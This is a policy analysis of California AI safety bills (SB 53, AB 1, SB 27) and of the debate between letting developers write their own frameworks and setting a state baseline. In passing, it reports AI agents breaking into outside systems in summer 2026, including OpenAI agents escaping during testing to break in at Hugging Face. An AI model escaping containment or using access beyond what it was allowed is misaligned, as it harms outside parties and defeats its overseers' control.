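In a March 2025 draft, the experts asked lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing the need for a system for reporting harmful models to the government (KALW, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify" in the final report. Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around it that July, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

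In this approach, trust means letting each developer choose how to manage its risks, and verification means that somebody else can check what the developer says. California enacted the trust almost completely but only part of the verification. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires incident reports, but it does not require outside evaluation, so its first year is a poor test of what full verification could achieve.

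### The November 2026 recommendations

After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to prepare new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Four outside experts advised the agencies, among them Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies how to design legal rules for AI. The state published the results on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals:

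- The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies report more kinds of safety incident and write protocols, checked by others, for containing their models and shutting them down. The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

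The reluctant company would lose its freedom to set its own minimum standard of safety. How much freedom it would lose depends on what the baseline requires, and legislators have not written one. They would also have to decide what "all AI companies" means. Read literally, the phrase includes a two-person start-up that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model, and a company that small could not sensibly run the same tests as OpenAI.

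The agencies recommended this in November, shortly after legislators had rejected a version of it by removing the state commission's minimum standard from SB 813.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article relays a statement from Newsom's office and quotes only supporters. One of them, AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wanted the governor to call a special session or act under his existing powers without waiting for the new legislature.

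### What AB 1 would require

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, turns several of these recommendations into a bill. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office. If all of the reluctant company's $250 million counts, it would have to:

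- assess its frontier models for catastrophic risk before it uses them internally and before it releases them;
- accept evaluators whom the state assigns and who work inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk;
- obey emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services.

The company could still write a bad framework, but it would gain less from it. An evaluator on the premises could see that staff had skipped an assessment or done it carelessly. Because the state assigns the evaluators, the company also could not choose a lenient one.

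Newsweek reports that an emergency order could suspend a model's training, use or release. This is lighter than an approval system because the company may go ahead until officials stop it. It resembles the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026, except that the power would come from a safety statute rather than export rules written for other purposes. Officials would still need a reason to act, and they would get no alarming test results from a company that runs no tests. The evaluators and the duty to assess models therefore matter more for such a company than the power to shut a model down.

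AB 1 would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the bill's sponsor, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), he accuses the company of losing control of its models and of failing to disclose this and related incidents in time. White reports the lawsuit separately from Bonta's monitoring of compliance with SB 53, so it probably rests on older laws. A 24-hour deadline for reporting such incidents would make a case about late disclosure much simpler.

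### What SB 27 would limit

SB 27 would control how much research the largest developers do and how soon they can use new models in that research. Lifland and colleagues describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027, though the figures in the bill are blank for now.

The first is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that it can use for frontier AI research and development. Suppose legislators set the cap at 50%. A developer with 100 units of computing power that uses 60 for research and 40 to serve customers would have to cut its research to 50. But if it bought another 20 units and used them all to serve customers, it could keep using 60 of its 120 units for research. The cap therefore slows developers with few customers the most, and lets a fast-growing developer expand its research.

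The other limit is a delay before a developer may use a model to automate frontier AI research. The delay runs for a set period after the developer last changes the model's weights. During that time, the developer may still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. With a delay of 60 days, a model whose weights last changed on 1 May 2027 could not be used to automate such research until the end of June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "waiting period", and announced in November that the company would voluntarily try one of 14 days.

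From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could further limit the rate of progress or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. The San Francisco Focal reports that the office could intervene only after certain findings, for example that AI was advancing too fast for developers to control it.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think it might, on a "quite optimistic" view, gain a year or so for safety research and for agreements elsewhere. They also identify serious weaknesses. Developers would have to publish reports on how they use their computing power, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Each developer could choose its own way of counting operations, and one with many kinds of chip could choose the combination that made its research share look smallest. The two limits also exempt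 models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could use smaller models for the research.

SB 27's starting date is also a problem. A California bill passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. To begin in April, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

SB 27 would not apply to the reluctant company, because it covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Most of the few companies above that threshold already have frameworks. Slowing them could let developers without a framework get closer to the frontier, although those developers might also slow down if they depend on distilling the leaders' models. SB 27 is a response to the pace of the leading companies, and lawmakers who want to reach the others need a different law.

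Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a stricter limit, a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. His bill appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package containing the moratorium would also create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

### The case for letting companies write their own frameworks

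Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, defend the approach in SB 53. They argue that because AI changes quickly, early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. They conclude that, since frontier companies hold much of the expertise, the state should let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, check it, and use what it learns to write better laws.

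The first premise, about speed, is largely true. SB 53 defined a critical safety incident in 2025, and within a year it was unclear, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office notes, whether the definition covered the break-in at Hugging Face. But some duties go out of date much more slowly than others. A requirement to test a model before using it, or to keep an agent from reaching the internet during a hacking test, would have been as sensible in 2024 as it is now. The premise is therefore a much stronger argument against writing particular tests and scores into a statute than against imposing a general duty to test or letting an agency choose and revise the tests.

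The premise about expertise is also true of the leading companies. It is less true of a developer that has never tested its models for severe risks, which may know less about their dangers than the UK's AI Security Institute does. Expertise also doesn't guarantee effort. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI standards, said at the launch of SB 27 that most companies neglect simple precautions that would make their work less dangerous. He blamed a lack of time and the fear of falling behind, White reports. Adler was speaking in support of a bill, but if he is right, companies need a reason to use the knowledge they have.

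The argument also assumes that weak frameworks will come to light, which holds for a document that anyone can read but not for a test that a company quietly skips. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Some contributors to their study have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. These interests differ so much that they are unlikely to push the argument in one direction.

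The argument works best for companies that want to be careful and know more than the state does. Following it would give the public little protection from companies that are reluctant to be careful.

### The case for a baseline standard

Supporters of a baseline argue that self-written frameworks let the least careful developer choose its own standard, and that a failure at that developer can hurt people who never dealt with it. They also argue that the state can set a better minimum than such a developer would choose.

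SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, and they use this freedom very differently. xAI's published framework lists procedures that it "may utilize", while its rivals' documents are much fuller. Competition may also weaken the better frameworks. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 27, said that "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks", and the leading companies' weaker pause pledges are consistent with that description. A baseline would at least stop companies from competing by doing less than the minimum.

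The harm to outsiders is easiest to show for cyberattacks, because attackers have used, or could use, models whose developers published no framework. For biological weapons, the argument depends more on forecasts.

The main question is whether a state can write a good minimum. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and the companies can pay experts far more than the state can. The state has begun to recruit. One contributor to the Carnegie study now works at the office, and AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. But expertise takes time to build, and auditors still lack common standards. A minimum written in a hurry could make companies spend money on tests that reveal little.

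The cost also depends on how closely the minimum follows what careful developers already do. Suppose the law covers five developers, and four already run a suitable test that costs each of them $5 million. If the law accepts that test, only the fifth developer has to pay for a new one, and the added cost to the industry is $5 million. If the law requires a slightly different test at the same price, all five have to pay, and the industry spends $25 million even though four of the developers gain little. Legislators can avoid most of this waste by specifying what developers must find out and letting them show that their own tests are suitable.

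Critics of strict rules often add that companies tend to do no more than the legal minimum. A company with an ambitious framework might cut it back to what the law requires and tell a court that it complied. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by keeping SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework and adding minimum requirements. Courts can also treat compliance with those requirements as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof.

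Some critics will say the bills favor the big laboratories. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for SB 27 but a weaker one for a baseline that actually covered "all AI companies", because a small company would find the same tests much harder to afford.

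Staff at these laboratories do not all share their employers' interests. Mowshowitz lists several at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the bills. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon approved of AB 1 but had doubts about SB 27's cap on the share of computing power. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027 and that industry standards alone are not enough. He was not endorsing either Californian bill.

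A baseline also helps only if it covers the developer. AB 1's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cover Mistral, and perhaps Z.ai because of its older GLM-4, but it would still not cover GLM-5. California would also have to persuade a court that its law applies to work done in Paris or Beijing.

### Choices that can weaken or strengthen any option

**Phasing duties by size.** AB 1 and SB 27 together would create three levels of duties: one for every developer with a model above 10^25 FLOP, one for those that also spend $100 million a year on frontier research, and one for those that spend $1 billion. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spends $1.5 billion a year and earns nothing, would face the strictest duties under AB 1, although SB 53's revenue test exempts it from writing a framework. The low-cost developer, whose largest training run took 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall outside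 all three levels.

A safe harbour is a rule that treats a company as complying if it follows a recognised standard. The AI Act has one for European harmonised standards. SB 53 has a narrower version, which lets a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services has approved the federal rule as a substitute. A safe harbour could be the best way to get a decent framework from a reluctant company, because adopting a good framework would cost the company less than writing a bad one and defending it in court. The result would depend on the quality of the recognised standard. If an industry body wrote the standard to suit its least careful members, the safe harbour would protect the conduct that the law was meant to stop.

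**Internal use.** AB 1 would require a developer to assess a model before using it internally, which SB 53 does not. But that assessment might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them. To prevent such an escape, a law has to cover the test itself. The November recommendation for independently checked containment protocols addresses this more directly than a duty to assess.

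**Who updates the rules.** SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, which the state's technology department advises each year. A 2025 draft would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. SB 1047 would have let a state agency write regulations with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. An agency can respond within months, and under AB 1 or SB 27 the Office of Emergency Services might respond within days. An office that can tighten a rule that quickly can also relax it just as fast under pressure from a governor or a large employer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the office to publish its reasons for every change, and by letting it raise the minimum alone but lower it only with the legislature's consent.
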